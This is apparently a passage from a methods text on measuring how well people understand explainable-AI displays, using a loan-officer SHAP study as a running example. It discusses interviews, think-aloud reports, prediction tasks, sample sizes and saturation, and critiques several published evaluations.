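Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal reports as data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can report a thought while they have it in mind, and saying it aloud slows them down but doesn't usually change how they think. They can also remember it fairly well straight after a short task. Their reports of reasons are less reliable, because they may never have thought about those reasons during the task and have to infer them afterwards. The shoppers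 had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they couldn't report it as a reason from memory.

The two sides disagree about how much of their own thinking people attend to, but they give similar advice for the loan interview. The table shows which questions each side could accept, judging by its arguments.

| Question or prompt | Nisbett and Wilson | Ericsson and Simon |
|---|---|---|
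| "Please keep talking" during the task | Acceptable as a record of what the officer noticed | Acceptable; close to their ideal |
| "What were you looking at here?" with a screenshot | Mostly acceptable, since it asks about her attention | Acceptable if it comes soon after the task |
| "How did you get there?" after she works out a score | Acceptable for the numbers she had in mind, but not for what made her choose that method | Acceptable, because she was thinking of those steps a moment ago |
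| "Why did you approve this one?" | Shows her ideas about good reasons for a loan | Doubtful, unless she recalls thinking of the reason at the time |
| "Did the plot change your decision?" | Not acceptable as evidence that it did | Not acceptable, unless she noticed the change as it happened |
| "What does this number stand for?" | Acceptable, since it asks for a belief | Acceptable for the same reason |

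The last row matters most for a study of understanding. If the officer says that the 0.40 is the pass mark, her answer is good evidence that she believes it, and the team doesn't need to know how she came to believe it. Nisbett and Wilson's argument is much more damaging to studies that ask whether an explanation influenced people's decisions.

To find out whether a display influences officers' decisions, a team has to vary the display. It could show half of the officers the same three bars in a different order. If those who see income at the top approve more applicants, the order has an effect, even if they all deny it.

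The team can also use other officers as onlookers, giving them the application without the plot and asking why somebody might approve it. If they name the same reasons as the officers who used the plot, the team learns little from those reasons about what the plot contributed. They might still be the true reasons, because lenders share many sound ideas about who repays loans. A reason that refers to something visible only on the plot is more informative.

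### People who understand more than they can say

Some people can use what they know without being able to describe it. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) asked people to run a simulated sugar factory by setting the size of its workforce. With practice, participants got better at reaching the production target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Instructions improved their answers but not their control of the factory. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues saw something similar when participants who had struggled with prior probabilities in a tutorial correctly answered questions that depended on them.

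In the loan study, one officer might work out every covered score but explain the plot by saying, "You sort of see where it ends up." A strict coder would give her no credit for the statement that the baseline and the bars add up to the score. Another officer might say, "It's an additive decomposition relative to the base value," and get credit for two statements. If he can't work out a covered score, he has learned the vocabulary but not what it means. He may not realize this, because being able to name a thing's parts is one cause of the illusion of explanatory depth.

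Fluent speakers have an advantage in any interview, as do people who explain things for a living or speak the interviewer's first language. Fluency and technical vocabulary don't always go together. *The explanation dialogues* reports a study in which nine legal experts answered a questionnaire about explanations of a credit decision, and six of them gave follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand, even though lawyers are used to giving precise reasons.

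The interviewer can make up for some of these differences by asking officers to do something instead of describing it.

- **Pointing.** "Show me what pushed her score above the average." An officer who points to the bars for income and years in the job has answered correctly without a single technical term.
- **Drawing.** "Draw the bars for an applicant whose score is exactly 0.40." Any drawing in which the bars cancel out is right, and so is one with no bars at all. An officer who draws one long bar from 0 to 0.40 has misunderstood the baseline.
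- **Prediction.** "Which of these five scores is under here?" With five options, a person who guesses will be right a fifth of the time. Three correct answers in a row would happen by luck in less than 1% of cases.

Chromik and colleagues asked participants to make predictions of this kind by choosing from five ranges of risk. Some participants who thought aloud relied partly on remembered colours to explain the model. The loan guide avoids this source of error by keeping the plot in view.

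These tasks work best for the first three statements, which concern the display and its arithmetic. It is much harder for an officer to show by pointing that she knows a bar isn't a cause. To test whether officers understand the limits of the plot, the interviewer could lay out cards with sentences such as "If you pay off your debts, your score will rise by 0.10" and ask which ones the bank could truthfully put in a letter to the applicant. Officers then only have to recognize a false claim, which is easier than explaining why it is false. An officer who rejects the claim may have guessed, so the interviewer should still ask for her reasons and accept a clumsily worded answer.

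Coders should also judge answers by their meaning, not their wording. "Everybody's score, evened out" correctly describes the 0.40, and the coding instructions should include it as an example. When a participant uses a technical term, the interviewer should ask what it means, even if the answer seems obvious. If a participant's explanation and task result disagree, the team should report both, because an officer who can read the plot but can't explain it will struggle when an applicant phones.

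### Felt and tested understanding in recent studies

Some recent studies still measure only how well people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed end users charts that explain a model's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. The text significantly increased their perceived understanding (by 0.35 in the study's statistical model) and perceived trust (by 0.26). The paper attributes part of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. If that is right, text that makes people feel they understand without teaching them anything could also make them trust the AI more.

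*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation for loan decisions. Participants who got counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different decision, reported a poorer understanding of the explanation than those who got feature-based ones, the family to which SHAP belongs (p = 0.015). Six participants nevertheless called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. A low rating could mean that people were confused, or that, like officer C, they had become aware of something the other groups never thought about. Only a test of their understanding could show which.

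*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a study with such a test. Participants saw explanations of three image classifiers and chose the one they thought would be most accurate on new images. They also rated how well they understood the explanations. The researchers decided against asking participants to predict a model's output, because highlighting the important parts of an image is unlikely to help anyone do that. The test task has to be one that the explanation can help with. In the loan study, officers could compare plots from two versions of the bank's model, one with a planted fault, and say which version they would rather use. With only two versions, an officer who guessed would be right half the time, so each officer would need to compare several pairs.

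People's confidence has often exceeded their performance in studies that measured both, including Kaur and colleagues' sessions and the cooking-video experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues. Chromik and colleagues' online participants also rated their understanding higher after seeing SHAP values. But they were tested only after seeing those values, so it is impossible to tell whether their actual understanding also rose. To find out, researchers would have to give the same test to a group that saw only the predictions.

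In Kaur and colleagues' survey, the more confident respondents also tended to read the plots more accurately, so confidence is of some use as a sign of understanding. Some people also become less confident, as the philosophy students did after the PatchLens workshop. Researchers should therefore compare felt and tested understanding person by person. If one officer expects eight correct answers and gets four, and another expects four and gets eight, the average expected score and the average actual score are both six. The group would look perfectly calibrated, although each officer misjudged her score by four questions.

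## What interview evidence can show beside tests and behaviour

A test can show that a loan officer got five of nine questions wrong, but it rarely shows what she was thinking when she answered them, which an interviewer can ask her about. Interviews are less useful for finding out how many other officers think the same way, whether the explanation tool's plot led them to think that way, and whether that thinking leads to worse decisions.

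### The reasoning behind an answer

*Explanation Navigator* reports interviews with nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants answered four questions about each of three displays and explained after every answer how they had arrived at it. One display was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws a curve for each feature to show how an applicant's score would change if only that feature changed.

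All nine participants tried to work out from the ICE curves which features had affected the current score most. One picked the feature with the steepest curve. But a steep curve only shows that the score would change quickly if the feature changed. If the loan applicant's debts are about average, her bar for debts may be close to zero even if the curve is steep. A test with the same question would have recorded this participant's ranking, but not that it was based on steepness.

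Wrong reasoning can also lead to a right answer. One participant, looking at a display of the same type as the loan plot, said that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This is probably good advice for the share of bills paid on time, and a test would count it as correct. But an applicant who applied the same reasoning to the loan plot would conclude that they should take on more debt.

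The participants' reasons also help explain why adding the right display often failed to correct people who looked for information in the wrong one. When participants saw all three displays together, they often kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, thought that the feature importance display agreed, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. A chatbot that supplied suitable displays didn't reliably correct people either, because it never told them why the first display couldn't answer their question. The researchers then built one that explains this, and in an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognize what a display doesn't show.

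The interviews suggested a reason for the errors, and the larger study tested a remedy based on it. The errors were less surprising, since the researchers had deliberately asked some questions that the displays couldn't answer. The wording may also have encouraged guesses, because "Which three features had the biggest impact" implies that the display contains an answer.

People tend to reveal beliefs that nobody expected when they describe a system in their own words. In Tullio and colleagues' study of the door screens, one participant believed that the manager set the colour by hand, which few researchers would have thought to list as a questionnaire option.

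### From interviews to survey questions

Once a team knows which mistakes people make, it can ask many more people about them, as Kaur and colleagues did when they moved from observed sessions to a survey. The loan team could use officers' own misreadings as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question:

What does the 0.40 on this plot stand for?

- The score an applicant needs to get the loan
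- The score of an applicant with average income, debts and years in the job
- The average of all the applicants' scores
- I don't know

The third option is right. If the team made up the wrong options itself, they might be so implausible that officers could find the right one by elimination. Someone who knows SHAP should also check that the wrong options are really wrong. For example, "The score the model gives when it knows nothing about the applicant" is a fair description of the 0.40, even though it sounds like a misunderstanding.

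The survey will probably show better understanding than the interviews, because some officers will recognize the right option although they couldn't have come up with it, and others will guess. The survey is still a much better way to find out how common a misreading is than counting the interviews in which it came up.

### How much eleven people can show

Suppose that a share p of all users hold a misconception, and that it always comes up when an interviewer talks to one of them. Each participant then has a 1 − p chance of not holding it, so the chance of meeting it at least once in n interviews is

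1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users who hold the misconception | Chance of meeting it in 8 interviews | In 11 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 91% | 14 |
| 10% | 57% | 69% | 29 |
| 5% | 34% | 43% | 59 |

A team that interviews 11 people will usually come across a misconception that 20% of users hold. More often than not, it will miss one that 5% hold, which could still affect 50 people at a bank with 1,000 loan officers.

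Real interviews find misconceptions less reliably than the table suggests, because people don't always reveal what they believe. If only half of those who hold a misconception show it in the interview, a misconception held by 20% of users is as hard to find as one held by 10% in the table. Better questions can therefore help as much as extra participants. A question that reveals the misconception in everyone who holds it requires about half as many interviews as one that reveals it half the time.

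Small samples are even less informative about how common something is. In Kaur and colleagues' sessions, 4 of the 11 participants (36%) noticed the suspicious peak at age 38. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 69%, so the result is compatible with few people noticing the peak or with most people noticing it.

A misconception that never comes up in a small study may not be rare. If it appears in none of 11 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for how common it is still reaches 28%. But a small study can show that a misconception is common if nearly everyone has it. All nine participants in *Explanation Navigator* tried to read importance from the ICE curves, and the interval for nine out of nine starts at 66%. If these nine people resemble other lay users, most lay users would make the same mistake when asked the same question.

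### Stopping when nothing new comes up

Researchers often justify a small number of interviews by saying that they reached saturation. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 to mean the point at which a theory built from data stabilizes. Researchers now use the term more broadly for the point at which new interviews add little or nothing to the findings. The *Explanation Navigator* team, for example, stopped after nine interviews because answers had largely converged.

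Studies disagree about how many interviews it takes before further ones stop producing new themes. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports that Guest, Bunce and Johnson analysed 60 interviews and found no new themes after the twelfth. Their participants were fairly similar and their questions were focused. Francis and colleagues needed 17 interviews, while Hagaman and Wutich needed 20 to 40 to find themes shared by several sites in different cultures. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, note that there is still no agreement on a minimum.

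Francis and colleagues proposed analysing a first batch of, say, ten interviews and stopping once another three in a row have added nothing new. This rule makes the decision to stop easy to check, but the interviews can still miss rare beliefs. A misconception that 5% of users hold has a 51% chance of not appearing in the first 13 interviews.

A new kind of participant can also bring up something new after the answers seem to have settled. *Lived experience at the core* interviewed 18 people with bipolar disorder and five health professionals about risk-taking. By the fifteenth interview, 35 of the eventual 39 kinds of behaviour had come up. The other four came from the last two interviews with patients and the five with professionals. A bank that interviewed only experienced loan officers could similarly reach saturation without learning what trainees make of the plot.

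Saturation also depends on how finely the team sorts the answers. A team using one broad code, such as "misreads the 0.40", may find nothing new after the second officer, while a team using separate codes for "pass mark", "average applicant" and "the bank's minimum" may keep adding new ones for weeks. Braun and Clarke reject saturation for reflexive thematic analysis because, in their view, researchers develop themes by interpreting the data, so there is no fixed set of themes that could run out.

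For the loan study, reporting how likely the interviews were to miss a misconception is more useful than writing "We reached saturation", which gives readers nothing to judge. The report could state, "We interviewed eight officers and would have had an 83% chance of meeting any given misconception held by a fifth of loan officers."

### Who takes part

All these calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the tool, which is rarely the case in interview studies. For instance, *Explanation Navigator* recruited people through flyers on social media.

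Conclusions about groups of users can rest on very few people. *ContextualSHAP* compared plots with and without generated text for a model that predicts liver disease. Five laypeople rated perceived understandability at an average of 1.55 out of 5 for the plot alone and 3.28 for the plot with text adapted to the case. Two doctors gave averages of 3.25 for the plot alone and 4.2 with the text. The paper concludes that experts prefer brief explanations. But if only half of all doctors preferred them, two doctors chosen at random would both do so a quarter of the time.

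The two doctors' ratings don't establish the paper's further claim that their expertise allowed them to interpret the SHAP plots directly. A doctor who knows what a raised liver enzyme means may still not know what the baseline of a SHAP plot stands for, and nobody tested whether these two did.

At the bank, officers who volunteer are probably more comfortable with charts than those who don't, and a manager who picks the participants may send the best ones. To discover misconceptions, the team should recruit a variety of officers, including trainees, people with decades of experience and somebody who avoids the plots whenever possible. Eight officers chosen this way would give a poor estimate of how common a misconception is. To estimate that, the team should draw names at random from the staff list and report how many people declined.

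### Predictions and explanations

Prediction tasks are quicker to score than interviews, and every participant gets the same cases. They also show whether people can use what they know. But a count of right and wrong predictions can hide the reasons for the wrong ones. If the right answer is 0.30, an officer who says 0.31 has made a slip, while one who says 0.50 may have the colours the wrong way round. An answer of 0.70 suggests the officer added up the bar lengths and ignored the colours.

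Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, tested a measure that takes the size of the error into account. Their 69 participants made 17 predictions about an AI that plays an extended version of tic-tac-toe. The AI scores every possible move as its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The prediction error is the difference between the scores of the move the AI chose and the move the participant expected. A wrong prediction therefore gets a small error if the AI scored the expected move almost as high as the one it chose.

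Half of the participants saw the original explanations and half saw a revised version. The two groups visibly differed on one of the 17 predictions when these were scored only as right or wrong, and on six when the errors were graded. Some differences would appear by chance among so many comparisons, but participants' written comments suggested a likely cause. The revised version listed the AI's top five options for its previous move, and over a third of those who saw the list said it was useful. In three of the six cases, the game had changed so much that the list was out of date, and people who had seen it chose moves from it significantly more often than those who hadn't.

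The predictions and comments can't show whether these people knew that the list referred to the previous move, but an interviewer could have asked them. If they didn't know, a clearer label might be enough. If they knew and relied on the list anyway, the designers might have to remove it when it no longer applies.

Measures of understanding can also contradict each other. In their 2018 guide, Hoffman and colleagues mention work by St-Cyr and Burns (2002) in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. They also cite Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory task, which people could perform better than they could explain. Both results are more than 20 years old and neither concerns explanations of AI, but they make it risky to infer good performance from a good explanation, or understanding from good performance.

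As a practical compromise, the guide suggests that researchers examine the mental models of 10 to 12 representative participants and compare them with performance. If the two agree, later studies could measure performance alone. This would save a lot of work, but 12 people are too few to show that the two measures agree. If understanding and performance correlated at 0.60 in a sample of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from 0.04 to 0.87. The guide more convincingly suggests comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers. Researchers can use this comparison to find possible reasons for the difference without claiming to measure how strong it is.

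### Ratings and performance in a nutrition task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared what people preferred with how well they performed. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food, and it was wrong in a quarter of cases. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

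In the first experiment, people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, they saw the AI's recommendation and made their own judgements about the plates, which is closer to how people would use such a system.

| | Predicting the AI's decision (183 people) | Judging the plates with the AI's help (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that showed similar plates more | 58% | 35% |
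| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues found that people's preference between explanations reversed when the task changed. In the more realistic task, people preferred the explanations that made it harder for them to notice the AI's mistakes, so a team that asked users which version they liked would have chosen the worse one for catching errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

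Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud during the realistic task and interviewed them afterwards. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. If the true share were 37%, at least eight of 11 people would prefer them only about 2% of the time. They suspect that thinking aloud made participants examine the explanations more carefully. That is plausible, but the experiments' participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so the difference could also come from who took part.

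What people said in these sessions didn't always match what they did either. Many said that similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw similar plates. Some hadn't noticed that the main picture showed different food from the other four. The sessions revealed how someone can miss an error while looking at the evidence, which the experiment couldn't show. But they would have been a poor basis for deciding which explanation protects people better.

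In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often persuaded people to follow an AI even when it was wrong, and didn't significantly improve their performance. In Buçinca and colleagues' realistic task, however, explanations raised the overall share of correct answers from 68% to 74%. Whether an explanation improves decisions evidently depends on the task and the display, so a good result in one study is weak evidence about another tool.

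### The PatchLens evaluation

Lincroft and colleagues evaluated PatchLens, their tool for viewing the internal states of language models, with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. Users can apply logit lens or drag an internal state from one prompt to another. If they drag the right state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model completes it with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

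The researchers randomly assigned 32 participants to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Afterwards, everyone filled in rating scales, took a multiple-choice test on how such models produce text, and answered three open questions in writing, but the researchers did not interview anyone.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
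| Average number of correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Participants who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The test didn't settle which tool teaches more. Transformer Explainer was ahead of PatchLens by 1.22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 ahead to 0.34 behind. A large advantage for PatchLens on this test is therefore unlikely, but the tools could be about equally good. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 questions, and would have needed about 200 participants to detect one of 1.22.

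The result also depends on who is included. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people, four of whom had repeatedly filled in the screening survey, changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. With all six included, the difference shrinks to 0.54 questions.

One of the 13 questions may have been unfair to PatchLens users. It asked what changes inside a model when a user adds examples to a prompt, and three of the four options, including the right one, mentioned the model's weights. Transformer Explainer uses that term, but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. A PatchLens user could have understood that examples only become part of the input but failed to recognize the right option. Without this question, the difference in scores is 0.91 points out of 12.

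The difference in behaviour is far too large to be due to chance, but the design of the tools probably explains much of it. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggested that people try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example sentence. The result shows that a tool can get beginners to write their own prompts, but not that they learned more by doing so or that PatchLens made them more curious.

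PatchLens users also reported less mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (p = 0.009). This was the only one of four experience measures that differed clearly between the groups, but the difference would remain significant after correcting for the four tests. The written answers suggest that the two groups struggled with different things. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Nearly half of Transformer Explainer users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with a tenth of PatchLens users. The answers averaged only about 15 words, so they show what people chose to mention, not everything they found difficult.

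Interviews could have clarified several of these results. An interviewer could have asked people who got the question about weights wrong to explain in their own words what examples do. She could also have asked participants what they wanted to find out with their prompts. One participant typed "Cats are made up of small mice" and let the model continue the pattern with dogs, perhaps to test whether it would follow a false pattern, or perhaps just to play. The interviewer could also have asked what the mental demand ratings referred to, since a lower rating might mean that PatchLens was clearer or that its users didn't go into the material as deeply.

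Twelve interviews, six for each tool, would have been enough to look for such reasons. The interviews should have come after the test, since explaining the material beforehand could have improved people's test answers. It would have made sense to include high and low scorers, and people whose ratings of their own understanding didn't match their scores.

The interviews could not have settled the comparison between the tools. Even if PatchLens users had given better explanations in all six interviews, readers still wouldn't know whether the average user learns more from PatchLens, especially if the researchers had chosen those six for their unusual scores. Interviews at the end also could not have shown how much people learned during the session, because nobody tested what they knew at the start. Answering either question would take more participants or another test.

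### What each claim needs

Suppose several loan officers say in interviews that paying off debts always raises an applicant's score. This is false for some models, including the one in the GAM Changer study. Many people who had never seen a SHAP plot would say the same thing. A report on these interviews could make four claims about the belief, and each needs different evidence.

The numbers in the table are rough. They assume an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the team compares groups, and a random sample when it estimates a share.

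| Claim | Evidence it needs | What interviews contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The misconception exists | One officer who states it after a neutral question and stands by it when the interviewer asks what she means, plus a check that it is false | Usually all the evidence the team needs |
| The misconception is common | The same question put to a random sample, with about 100 officers for a margin of ten percentage points either way | The wording of the question and realistic wrong options |
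| The plot causes the misconception | Random assignment to the plot or to no plot, followed by the same questions, with about 80 officers per group to detect a difference between 40% and 20% | Possible reasons, such as officers reading a negative bar as advice to reduce the feature |
| The misconception harms decisions | Cases in which paying off debts would lower the score, and a comparison of the advice from officers whose belief the team has corrected, chosen at random, with the advice from the others | Examples of how officers apply the belief, which help the team to choose realistic cases |
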